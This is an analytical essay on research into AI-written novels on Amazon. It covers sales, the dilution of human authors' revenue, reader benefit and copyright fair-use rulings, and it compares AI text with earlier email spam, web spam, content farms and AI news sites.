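Novels with substantial AI text sold worse than the others, and they made up only 10.5% of the novels in the top 5% by sales. But the gap narrowed quickly. Such a novel earned 24% as much as one with no AI text in 2023 and 59% as much in 2025.

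AI novels' share of sales in the sample rose from 0.2% in early 2023 to 20.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The 12.1% in the table is lower because it covers every launch since 2023, including months when AI novels were rare. The sample leaves out books published before 2023 and almost everything from traditional publishers, so neither figure is a share of all the novels Amazon sells.

Each week, the researchers also ranked the sampled novels within eight genres and listed the top 25 in each. By the first half of 2026, about 31% of the novels new to these lists had substantial AI text. The lists are much easier to get onto than Amazon's own bestseller charts, because each novel competes only with others in the sample. Of the sampled novels, 4,365, or 30%, made a list at some point.

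A few AI novels sold very well. Before Amazon's cut, the most successful brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 sales in a year, and eight books under one author's name brought in $1.7 million. These amounts may be too high, because the sales data don't separate purchases from Kindle Unlimited loans. If the data count a loan as a sale at full price, a loan that earned the author about $1.29 in page reads could appear as $5 of revenue.

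### Testing the 38-fold growth figure

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the catalogue of released novels grew 38.3-fold and the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold. Quarterly sales grew only 7.3-fold and quarterly revenue 8.9-fold. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article for a research centre at MIT, Krass cites the gap between the 38-fold growth in the catalogue and the 7-fold growth in sales as evidence that AI books are flooding the market.

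The 38.3 figure is the total number of novels in the sample after 13 quarters divided by the number published in the first quarter. Because the sample contains nothing published before January 2023, this total would have grown 13-fold even if authors had published the same number of novels every quarter. Dividing 38.3 by 13 gives 2.9, so quarterly releases averaged about three times those of the first quarter, which is a large increase but far less than 38-fold.

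The sales and revenue figures also start from an almost empty sample. Only about 376 of the novels (14,419 / 38.35) came out in the first quarter of 2023, and many of those were on sale for just part of it. Amazon's customers were also buying plenty of older novels, which the sample excludes. The 8.9-fold rise in revenue therefore comes mostly from novels being added to the sample, and is weak evidence of how fast Amazon's market for novels grew.

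Comparing the 19.2 with the 8.9 looks fairer, since both describe a single quarter. Together they imply that the average selling novel earned 54% less in early 2026 than in early 2023. But novels usually sell best when they are new, and in early 2023 every novel in the sample was new or on advance order. Suppose authors publish 100 novels a quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter 1,300 novels are selling, and they earn

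100 × $1,000 + 1,200 × $200 = $340,000,

compared with $100,000 in the first quarter. The number of selling novels has grown 13-fold and revenue only 3.4-fold, so revenue per novel has dropped by 74%. Yet each new novel earns exactly what the first ones did.

The launch window avoids this problem because it compares novels at the same age. Average launch-window revenue fell 14%, from $20,134 for 2023 launches to $17,312 for 2025 launches. That 14% fall is a much better figure to quote than any of the multiples.

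Books with substantial AI text can't explain most of the growth in this sample, although Krass also writes that they are largely responsible for the increase in books published. The sample has some 9,500 more novels than the roughly 4,900 that authors would have published in 13 quarters at the first quarter's rate. Only 2,880 novels in the sample have substantial AI text, which is at most 30% of the extra ones. More than 4,000 of the extra novels have no detected AI text. Either human authors caused much of the crowding, or the sample's first quarter was unusually small, in which case all the growth multiples are too high.

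### Whether human-written novels earn less

Average revenue per book can fall just because more low-earning books are published. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that this doesn't explain the 14% drop they found, but their own breakdown suggests that it explains much of it. If each group of novels had kept earning what it did in 2023, the growing share of AI novels would have produced 95% of the drop. Using 2025 earnings instead gives 46%.

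The better evidence for dilution comes from the novels with no detected AI text. Their average launch revenue fell by 17%. They sold 27% fewer copies on average, at prices about 14% higher, so price cuts don't explain the loss.

The typical human author lost much less than 17%. Median revenue per novel fell from $6,640 to $6,334, or 4.6%. Most of the loss therefore fell on novels that earned more than the median. Revenue still falls by 16% when the influence of the top and bottom 1% is limited, so the loss wasn't confined to a handful of hits.

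The size of the loss also depends on which novels count as human-written. A single flagged passage moves a novel into the "light" group, and some of those flags must be mistakes. The light group earned more in 2025 than in 2023. Adding it to the group with no AI text shrinks the fall in average revenue from 17% to 12%.

Some of the supposedly human novels might be AI novels that the detector missed. For that to explain the whole fall, a third of the 2025 group would have to be undetected AI novels earning as much as the detected ones, or 17% if they earned nothing. Chakrabarty and colleagues dismiss the idea because Pangram's miss rate was 0.14% in its own tests. But detectors can miss far more than that. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, in which leading detectors caught 97% of literary prose from ordinary prompts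 but only 3% from a model trained further on one author's work. Even so, a third of the group is many novels, and the detector would have to miss every passage in each of them.

Another possibility is that successful authors started using AI. That would move them out of the human group and lower its average, even if no author earned less. Reimers and Waldfogel's evidence counts against this, because in the eight small subcategories where they followed individual authors, those who had done well before 2023 were less likely to use AI. The most convincing test would follow the income of the same human authors over several years, but Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report such a test.

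The timing fits dilution only loosely. Average revenue rose in 2024 for all three groups of novels, even though AI novels were multiplying. Factors other than AI must have raised revenue that year, and such factors could also have contributed to the fall in 2025.

### Comparing genres

Human novels lost the most sales in the genres where AI novels are most successful, as we would expect if AI novels were taking their sales.

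| Genre | Change in launch revenue per novel with no AI text, 2023 to 2025 | AI novels' share of the sample's top-25 places, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery, thriller and crime | −37% | 33.5% |
| Crime and suspense romance | −35% | 24.3% |
| General and contemporary fiction | −38% | 21.8% |
| Speculative and adventure romance | −36% | 20.3% |
| General romance | −8% | 15.7% |
| Science fiction, adventure and dystopian | −4% | 15.7% |
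| Sports romance | −19% | 12.6% |
| Fantasy, supernatural and horror | +35% | 5.8% |

(AI novels here are those with substantial AI text.)

The paper's best evidence for dilution is that human novels lost more than a third of their revenue in all four genres where AI novels held over 20% of the top places, and much less in the others. Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasize fantasy, the genre AI novels reached last and to the smallest extent. They argue that if a general slump had caused the losses, fantasy should have suffered too.

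They also call their comparisons associational, meaning that the two things go together but one may not cause the other. There are only eight genres, and fashions in fiction change, so fantasy could have had a good couple of years for reasons unconnected with AI. The science fiction group has only 442 novels, so a few hits can move its average a long way. The two columns also aren't independent, since AI novels gain top places whenever human novels sell badly, whatever the reason.

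The paper's other comparison of top places adds little. As the AI share of releases rises from 0.4% to 25%, the human share of top-25 places falls from 88% to 63%. Assigning the places at random would have produced a similar fall, because the number of places is fixed and more AI novels were competing for them.

Kindle Unlimited ought to make dilution worse, because its authors are paid from a shared fund. Human novels' sales lead over AI novels is indeed smaller, by 8.5 percentage points, in the genres with the most Kindle Unlimited titles. But this comparison uses only six genres, split into two groups. The smaller lead could also mean that subscribers are more willing to try an unknown author when a loan costs them nothing extra. The data don't include page reads, which the researchers would need to find out whether human authors lost income.

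Chakrabarty suggested to Rogelberg that AI books fill the "related books" listings, so a little-known author's book may never appear there. That is plausible and would hurt authors even if nobody bought the AI books. The researchers couldn't test it because they had no access to Amazon's recommendations or search results.

Human-written genre novels earned less at launch in 2025 than in 2023, with the median down about 5% and the mean down 12% to 17%. Dilution by AI novels probably explains part of the decline, though nobody has shown how much, and it is a weaker explanation than the headline multiples suggest.

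### What readers think of AI books

Reimers and Waldfogel have no sales figures, so they use the number of customer ratings instead. In older data that included both measures, the number of ratings had a moderate correlation with sales, 0.6, about seven months after publication.

The averages given earlier (5.9 ratings for an AI book and 81.9 for a human one) don't adjust for the books' ages. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore recorded each book's ratings in February and April 2026, estimated how quickly books of each age gain ratings, and projected each book's total six years after publication. On these projections, books with AI text had 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They also averaged 4.22 stars, compared with 4.46 for the others.

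AI books in the eight subcategories had 89% fewer projected ratings than human ones in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025, so the gap is shrinking. Much of it exists because less successful writers use AI more, and their books would have attracted fewer readers anyway. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the ones with AI text had 35% fewer ratings in 2023 and 29% fewer in 2025.

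### How AI books could benefit readers by 7%

Reimers and Waldfogel then asked how much consumer surplus readers would lose if the AI books disappeared. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. The researchers inferred each book's appeal from its projected ratings, then used a standard model of consumer choice to predict what readers would do without the AI books. Some would pick another new book and lose little, while others would buy none of the new books.

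By this estimate, AI books raised the benefit readers got from new e-books by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Each percentage covers only the books released that year, so the 2025 figure doesn't mean that AI raised the benefit from all reading by 7.2%.

The estimate depends on how easily one book can replace another. Reimers and Waldfogel measure this on a scale from 0, where new books are no closer substitutes for each other than for anything else, to 1, where they are perfect substitutes. Their main value, 0.443, comes from their earlier research on book ratings. Using 0.75 instead lowers the 2025 gain to 3.2%, and using 0.25 raises it to 9.8%.

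The model can estimate how much readers gain from AI books, but it can't show whether the books harm them. It assumes that people can ignore an unwanted book without any time or effort, so adding a book always helps or makes no difference. It leaves out the time they spend sorting through bad books, and it counts a rating as a sign of appeal even if the buyer regretted the purchase.

The same model implies that human authors lost readers, although Reimers and Waldfogel don't report this. In the model, the benefit from a set of books is roughly proportional to their combined appeal raised to the power 0.557 (that is, 1 − 0.443). For AI books to raise the benefit by 7.23%, they must have raised the combined appeal by a factor of

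1.0723^(1/0.557) = 1.13.

AI books therefore had about 12% of the readership of 2025's new e-books (0.13 / 1.13), though they made up more than half of the titles. A little under half of those readers would otherwise have read another new e-book, so human-written books lost about 5% of their readership. With the other two values, the loss is about 3% or 9%. All three figures depend on the model's assumption about how readily readers switch, so they aren't measurements. But readers can gain from AI books even if human authors lose readers.

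### Whether established authors publish less

In the same eight subcategories, Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors who first published between 2010 and 2022, adjusting for how output normally changes over a career. These authors' output held steady until mid-2023 and then rose. By contrast, studies of online image markets have found that human artists produced less after AI arrived.

This is good evidence that AI hasn't driven established authors out, at least in those subcategories, but it doesn't show that they earn as much as before. An author may publish more books to make up for each one selling fewer copies. About 10% of established authors' recent books also contain AI text, including some of the additional books.

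Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasize how much AI increases output. Of 385 authors who kept publishing novels with substantial AI text after their first one, 287 published faster than before. But that count leaves out everyone who stopped, and it includes newcomers, for whom any further book counts as an increase. The 374 authors who had already published before their first AI novel kept publishing at about the same average rate, with 0.314 books a month before it and 0.308 after.

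### Where the two studies conflict

| | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Reimers and Waldfogel |
|---|---|---|
| Books covered | Self-published genre novels that reached Amazon's top 1.5 million | All kinds of English-language e-books on Amazon |
| Measure of success | Sales and revenue at launch | Ratings, projected to six years |
| Human-written books over time | Revenue per book down 17% on average, 5% at the median | Readership per book roughly steady |
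| Established authors | Those who adopted AI published about as much as before | Published more |
| Readers | No estimate | 7% more benefit from 2025's new e-books |

Most of these findings are compatible. Authors can publish more and earn less from each book, and readers can gain even if authors lose. The findings conflict on human-written books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that each sold 27% fewer copies, while Reimers and Waldfogel found that each had about as many readers as before.

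The choice of average may explain much of the gap. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithms of the ratings, which limits the influence of bestsellers, and the median novel in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study lost only about 5% of its revenue. The samples also differ. Nearly all of Chakrabarty and colleagues' novels (14,385 of 14,419) sold at least one copy in their launch window, while about 41% of the books in Reimers and Waldfogel's main sample had no current Amazon sales rank. Books that hardly anyone was going to buy have few sales to lose, so dilution would be hard to see in a sample with so many of them.

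Projecting the ratings also adds some uncertainty. A book from December 2025 had been on sale for only about four months when the researchers last checked it, so they had to extrapolate most of its six-year total. If ratings now build up more slowly than before, the projections will understate the decline.

### Reviewers who suspect AI

Customers can't avoid AI books unless they recognize them, and Amazon doesn't label them. To find out whether customers recognize AI books, Dibia examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories in early 2026. A language model scored each review for whether the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Dibia checked 50 scores by hand and disagreed with one.

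Only 38 of the reviews (4.4%) met the threshold for suspicion. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening and 0.8% for American history. Three books accounted for all 13 suspicious reviews in the generative AI category.

These reviews are a poor guide to which books contain AI text. Two reviewers alleged AI use in books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify, seven offered no evidence and eight relied on prose style. Others were more concrete, such as a complaint that a gardening author didn't exist and that photographs showed the wrong plants. The book's subject also affected whether reviewers suspected AI. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4% if it was about gardening, history or self-help.

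Suspicion of AI use didn't seem to hurt these bestsellers' rankings. The suspected books had a median rank of 5.5 in their categories and the others 7.0, a difference that chance could easily produce. *The ChatGPT Millionaire* averaged 4.1 stars, although half of the 18 critical reviews that Dibia collected for it accused the author of using AI. But the study included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any books that suspicion kept off the charts. The most popular books also get more reviews, so they are more likely to be accused.

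### Market dilution in copyright law

AI companies train language models on copies of books, often without permission. American law permits some unauthorized copying as "fair use", and judges deciding whether copying qualifies must consider how it affects the market for the copied work. The simplest harm occurs when people buy a copy instead of the original. Under a broader theory, called market dilution, a company also harms authors if it copies their books to build a model that produces many competing books, even if none of those repeats the authors' words.

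In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Before ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria repeatedly asked whether AI content could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). TorrentFreak quotes his example of a reader who buys a romance novel written by a language model instead of one written by a person.

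Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025 because the authors suing it had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. But he also wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quotes him as saying the ruling meant only that these authors "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record".

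Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup had rejected the dilution theory in a case against Anthropic. According to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is*, he held that competition from AI-written books that don't infringe copyright isn't a harm copyright law recognizes. The US Copyright Office has endorsed the theory, so the disagreement is about law as well as evidence.

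Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their study as the kind of evidence Chhabria found missing. It does address his question about how AI books affect the sales of competing books. But it covers self-published genre fiction, and writers of other kinds of books would have to show a similar effect in their own markets. They would also have to connect the harm to the copying, because competition alone doesn't infringe copyright. That would be harder if a model trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright books could have produced as many competing books. A publisher supplied the sales data under an agreement that forbids their release, so Meta's experts would presumably want access to them before accepting the results.

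The researchers also looked for a link between AI novels and existing books. They counted phrases of five or more words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the top human-written ones and 19.1% in a set of literary prizewinners and nominees. Krass describes this as a high degree of copying, but the paper says the measure can't establish copying from any particular book. The human-written genre novels are also much closer to the AI novels than to the literary books, so most of the difference between the AI novels and the literary books probably comes from genre fiction's reliance on familiar phrases.

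No appeals court has yet ruled on dilution in the Meta case. The thirteen authors asked to appeal the fair use decision early, and Meta opposed the request. On 8 July 2026 Chhabria made them wait so that the question could reach the appeals court with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

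## Comparing AI text with earlier spam and content farms

Bulk text was a nuisance long before ChatGPT. Spam once made up most of the world's e-mail, and in 2004 about one in seven English web pages existed only to fool search engines. People kept using both e-mail and the web. If the remedies that worked then still work, readers may not see much AI text even if it makes up a large share of what is published.

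### E-mail spam

Spam made up 44.99% of e-mail worldwide in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026), which measures it through its own products. Around 2009 and 2010, when the problem was at its worst, most security companies estimated that spam made up between 80% and 90% of e-mail.

Spam's share of all mail has roughly halved, from 85% to 45%, but this understates the improvement. The number of spam messages for every 100 other messages has fallen from 567 to 82, about a seventh as many.

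Both percentages describe the mail people send, which is very different from what reaches an inbox. If spam is 85% of all mail and a filter catches 99% of the spam, about six spam messages get through for every 100 wanted ones, so spam is about 5% of the inbox. Filters protected readers, but spammers still send about four messages for every five that other people send.

Email spam is fairly easy to filter. A spammer typically sends nearly the same message to a huge number of people, so once a few of them report it, the mail provider can block the other copies. The provider can also refuse mail from servers with a bad record. Blocking spam draws few objections because hardly anyone wants it.

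### Web spam in 2004

The best early count of spam web pages is in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006). The researchers read 17,168 English pages drawn at random from a crawl that Microsoft's search engine made in August 2004. They judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam, meaning pages made to attract search traffic and not to be useful to readers. Many were little more than lists of popular search terms.

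The true share was probably higher, because Microsoft's crawler favoured well-connected pages and already discarded some spam. Estimates from other studies range from 6% to 22%.

Spam made up about 70% of the pages on .biz addresses and 35% on .us, but the sample from .edu contained none. AI text is also rare on .edu today. But in 2004 spam was more common in French (about 25%) and German (22%) than in English, whereas AI text is more common in English.

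The researchers then looked for ways to recognise spam automatically. Some pages repeated the same text over and over, which made them unusually easy to compress. Others strung together random words. To catch both, the researchers scored how predictable each page was by averaging

−log P(word | the two words before it)

over the page. This is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure behind some of today's AI detectors, with a table of three-word sequences in place of a large language model. Spam was common at both ends of the scale, since repetition is very predictable and random words are very unpredictable.

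The best single clue, compressibility, caught only 27.9% of the spam. A classifier that combined all the clues caught 86.2% and wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the other pages. If a search engine had removed everything the classifier flagged, spam would have fallen from 13.8% of the pages to 2.2%. That figure is optimistic, because spammers would have changed their pages once they noticed.

### Demand Media and Google's Panda update

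Content farms avoided this kind of filter by paying people to write readable articles. The best known was Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow and chose its subjects by studying what people searched for. CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* quotes the company's stock market filing, which reported an average of over 5,700 articles and videos a day in the second quarter of 2010, from more than 10,000 freelancers. Columbia Journalism Review put the total online at more than 2 million pieces.

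Demand Media paid writers $15 for a short article, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Writing Life* (2010), which compares the job to working at McDonald's. Poynter reports the same rate, and $20 for a video. It also reports that the company expected to pay its contributors $17 million, or 8.5% of revenue, in a year when it took in $200 million. Their share of content revenue must have been higher, because the company had other businesses too.

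Google responded in February 2011 with a ranking change that became known as Panda. It announced in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that the change would lower the ranking of sites that copied from others or were of little use, and noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. Panda applied only in the United States at first. When Google extended it to other languages that August, it typically affected 6% to 9% of searches, according to *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011). These are shares of searches whose results changed, so they don't show how much content-farm material disappeared from the results.

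Panda's demotions seemed to match users' views of which sites were bad. Google had recently released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results, and Panda demoted 84% of the few dozen sites they blocked most, although Google hadn't used the blocking data to design Panda.

Google's first round of changes missed eHow, the most famous target. Figures from the search analytics firm Sistrix, reported by Fortune (2011), showed eHow gaining visibility in Google's results while competitors such as Mahalo lost it. A later round did hit eHow. Sistrix estimated that eHow's search visibility fell by 66%, which its owner, Demand Media, disputed, according to Adweek's *Demand Media*. Visibility is an index of rankings, and actual visits fell by less. Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter* reported that the company's traffic fell by nearly 25%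 between January and July 2011. eHow's American visitors fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, a drop of 34%, according to Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*.

By contrast, *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views* reports that page views across the company's sites were 26% higher in 2011 than in 2010, and revenue 28% higher. The two sets of figures can both be right. Demand was growing fast before Panda, so its traffic could fall during 2011 and still average more than in 2010. The total also includes sites other than eHow.

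Investors judged the damage serious, and Demand's share price fell from $24.57 in March 2011 to $5.62 by October. By November an analyst was telling Fortune (2011) that Demand planned to publish less and concentrate on quality. So Panda changed what a content farm published, but it took more than one attempt, and tens of millions of people kept reading eHow.

### Machine-translated pages

Before ChatGPT, software was also filling parts of the web with translated text. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from Common Crawl pages saved between December 2017 and February 2020. They grouped sentences that were translations of one another, and 57.1% of the sentences were in groups spanning three or more languages.

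That 57% is a share of a collection containing only sentences that have a translation somewhere, though people often quote it as the share of the web that is machine-made. Only 9.4% of the English sentences on those pages had a translation, and 17.5% of the French. So at most 9.4% of the English sentences could belong to the larger groups, and many of those were presumably the originals.

The researchers inferred machine translation from quality rather than detecting it directly. Quality fell steadily as the number of languages rose. Sentences in eight or more languages scored 68.3 on an automatic quality measure, against 74.5 for those in only two. The most widely translated text also had rather little substance. When the researchers looked up a sample of 100 such sentences, most came from articles that needed no expertise, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners.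 They suspect that somebody wrote these articles in English to earn advertising money, then translated them in bulk to earn more.

Smaller languages were affected most. The paper concludes that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the web in those languages, but gives no single percentage. Not all of this text is spam. People who collect translated text from the web told the researchers that most of what they find in smaller languages comes from common translation plug-ins, which any site owner can install.

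### Automated and copied books

Books have a similar history. Philip Parker, a professor at the business school INSEAD, wrote software that produces books by filling templates with material from databases. By 2008 Amazon listed more than 200,000 of his titles, many of them market forecasts for very narrow products. One, about 60-milligram containers of fromage frais, won a prize for the oddest title of the year. At the average rate for 2025, people publish 200,000 e-books containing AI text in about six weeks.

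Other publishers copied existing text. The German company VDM sold printed collections of Wikipedia articles through imprints such as Alphascript and Betascript, which had tens of thousands of titles on Amazon by 2010. Wikipedia's licence allows this if the publisher gives credit, but some buyers hadn't realised they could read the same text for free.

Around 2011 the Kindle store had a wave of junk books made from "private label rights" text. The owner of such text sells it cheaply to any number of people, and each may publish it under their own name. The same book could therefore appear many times with different titles and authors. Amazon responded by removing what it called undifferentiated versions. This approach made sense because software can easily find two books with the same wording. Nobody seems to have published a count of these books, though, so it isn't clear how well it worked.

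The self-publishing boom after 2008 also multiplied the number of new titles, most of which weren't spam. Bowker counted about 391,000 self-published ISBNs in 2012, roughly five times as many as in 2007. By 2022 there were 2.46 million, so authors had faced rapidly growing competition, about 20% more titles a year, over a decade in which AI played almost no part. From 2022 to 2025 the number of ISBNs grew more slowly, by about 13% a year, but Kindle releases have roughly tripled since 2022.

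### NewsGuard's count of AI news sites

The nearest successor to the content farm is the AI-run news site. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has been counting these sites since 2023. Its total rose from 49 to 125 within weeks, according to MediaPost, and had reached 1,121 by 11 November 2024 (O'Connor, 2024, *Watch Out*). By 17 March 2026 it was 3,006 sites in 16 languages (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*). The latest figure, published in July 2026, is 3,749 (Jordaan, 2026, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*).

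To get onto the tracker, a site must meet four conditions:

- AI clearly produces a substantial portion of its content.
- There is strong evidence that nobody supervises the content properly, such as chatbot error messages left in articles.
- An ordinary reader could take it for the work of human journalists.
- It doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI.

NewsGuard's (2026) announcement of a new detection system lists only three conditions, leaving out the one about supervision. Most American newspapers that publish AI articles don't tell readers, so a real local paper that used AI heavily but checked its work could meet the other three. If NewsGuard has really dropped the supervision condition, its newer totals cover a wider group of sites than its older ones.

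NewsGuard has also changed how it finds sites. Pangram's detector now picks out candidates and NewsGuard's analysts check them, so some of the recent growth may come from better searching. In March NewsGuard said the number was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month, but over the next four months it rose from 3,006 to 3,749, or about 190 a month. NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers, who have more reason to buy it if the problem is getting worse.

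The count is too low as a total. Manach's list has about 15,000 sites in French alone, though he uses different criteria. Neither list shows what share of all sites the listed ones make up or how many people read them. O'Connor wrote that a site claiming to cover local news is more likely than not to be fake. Even if that is right for a site picked at random, people don't choose their news sites that way. In France, even the AI sites that had done well in Google Discover got only about 2.5% of page views.

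Some of these operations look much like the old content farms. Brown Brothers Media, for example, bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI articles. It stopped publishing in September 2026 after an investigation by Futurism, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites and Turns Them Into AI-Powered* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). Others spread propaganda. NewsGuard links 358 of its 3,006 sites, about 12%, to a pro-Russian influence operation.

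### The cases side by side

| Case | Share of items | Output | Cost per item | Producers | Main filter | What readers still see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail spam | 80–90% around 2009–2010; 45% in 2025 | Unknown | Far below a cent | Professional spammers | Mail providers | About 5% of an inbox, in the example above |
| Web spam, 2004 | 13.8% of English pages | About 8 million English pages in a crawl of 105 million | Close to zero | People seeking search traffic | Search engines | 2.2% of pages, if a search engine had used the classifier |
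| Demand Media, 2010 | Unknown | Over 5,700 items a day | $15 an article | Over 10,000 freelancers | Panda | eHow had 46.3 million US visitors in September 2013 |
| Machine translation, 2017–2020 | At most 9.4% of English sentences; more in small languages | Up to 3.6 billion sentences in groups of three or more languages | Close to zero | Content farms and ordinary site owners | Rules that spot translation plug-ins | Unknown |
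| Automated and copied books | Unknown | Over 200,000 titles from Parker alone | Unknown | A few publishers, many resellers | Amazon's removal of duplicates | Unknown |
| AI news sites | Unknown | About 15,000 sites in French | About a cent an article (assumed) | Mostly search marketers, in France | Google's ranking, advertisers' blocklists | About 2.5% of page views, France, October 2025 |
| AI text on the web | 10–33% of English pages; half of new articles | Unknown | About a cent an article (assumed) | Everyone from spammers to local businesses | Search ranking | 14% of articles in Google's results, June 2025 |
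| AI books on Amazon | 53% of new e-books in 2025 | About 1.6 million in 2025 | $10 in the earlier example | Newcomers and some established authors | Sales ranking, upload limits | 12% of sales in a sample of genre novels |

AI text's share is not unprecedented. At its peak, spam made up a higher share of e-mail than any of the AI shares here, and web spam in 2004 made up a larger share of English pages than AI text does in Pew's 10% estimate. But the percentages measure different things. A page counted as spam in 2004 only if a person had looked at it and found it useless, whereas pages are classed as AI text by their wording, whether or not they are useful.

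### What is new about AI text

**Each text is different.** Amazon could find resold e-books because they shared the same wording. A language model can write a thousand books on herbal remedies without repeating a paragraph, so a search for duplicates won't find them. Manach told Jordaan that AI news sites paraphrase other outlets' articles to avoid accusations of duplicate content.

Unique text existed before language models. Demand Media's articles were unique and readable, but they cost $15 each. Web spammers got unique text for almost nothing by stringing random words together, but the result was unreadable. Buyers of private label rights got readable text cheaply, but other buyers got the same text. Language models can produce text that is unique, readable and cheap.

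AI text escapes duplicate filters, and most of the clues that identified spam in 2004 don't work on it either. It doesn't usually repeat itself enough to compress unusually well, and it uses common words about as often as people do. But its predictability still helps to identify it, and modern classifiers do far better on undisguised AI text than the 2004 classifier did on spam.

**AI text costs far less than paid writing.** At an assumed price of $20 per million words, a 500-word article from a language model costs one cent, so the $15 that Demand paid for one article would buy 1,500. Demand's daily output of 5,700 pieces would have cost about $85,500 at its article rate, compared with $57 using the model.

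AI text changes who can run a content farm more than how profitable one is. If contributors received only 8.5% of Demand's revenue, free articles would have helped the company but not transformed it. Demand had far more writers than one person could hire, but now a single site can match its output. More than 40 French media companies took legal action against an AI site that they accused of plagiarising some 6,000 articles a day, and Manach says he has seen one search marketer publish thousands a day. Getting people to read the articles still takes money or skill, as it did in 2010.

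**Many producers of AI text aren't spammers.** Companies pay PR Newswire to send their press releases to the media. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of those releases contained AI text in June 2026, about twice the share a year earlier. The figure is Pangram's own, and a release can contain AI text without being mostly written by AI. But the companies are ordinary businesses announcing their earnings and products. A dog-walking service that has a chatbot describe its prices isn't a spammer either, nor is a novelist who has one draft a chapter.

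Some people who publish AI text without running content farms have more in common with the site owners who installed translation plug-ins, or with the writers who joined the self-publishing boom, than with spammers. Nobody has measured how much AI text comes from them and how much from content farms, so it is hard to say which precedent fits best.

### Whether filtering could work again

The history of e-mail is the best argument against alarm about AI text. Spam outnumbered wanted mail several times over and cost almost nothing to send, yet filters kept most of it out of people's inboxes.

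Mail providers filter spam by judging the sender as well as the message, and somebody filtering AI news sites can do the same. Manach thinks AI detectors make too many mistakes, so he looks instead at how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, who owns the site, and which other sites share its advertising account. This way he has traced more than 75% of the French sites to fewer than 300 operators, and blocking those operators is much less work than judging millions of articles.

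Google and Meta could also block more than three-quarters of visits to the French AI sites, much as a few large email providers can block spam from most people's inboxes. According to GESTE, Google supplies more than 60% of the sites' traffic and Meta another 17%.

Panda worked on Demand Media partly because the company couldn't abandon eHow, a famous site with years of articles on it. An operator with a hundred cheap sites can abandon the ones that Google demotes and start more, so a filter has to recognise the owner behind each new site, even when the owner hides their identity. Jordaan reports that about 100 of the French operators already run networks of more than 20 sites each, and that some use them to raise other sites' rankings with links, a trick that web spammers were using in 2004.

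The companies that could act against AI text also have less reason to do so than mail providers have to block spam. A mail provider earns nothing from delivering spam, but Amazon takes a cut of every book it sells, including those written by AI. Sadeghi and colleagues note that advertising systems place ads on content farms without regard to quality, so well-known brands end up funding the farms.

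People disagree about whether the rest of AI text should be filtered at all, whereas users who reported spam were nearly unanimous. Some readers may not care that a model wrote a useful plumbing guide or an enjoyable romance, while others would refuse to open either if they knew. A search engine can demote useless pages without settling that argument, as Google did in 2011. But readers who want to avoid AI text altogether would need it to be labelled, and the dog-walker and the novelist have little reason to label theirs.
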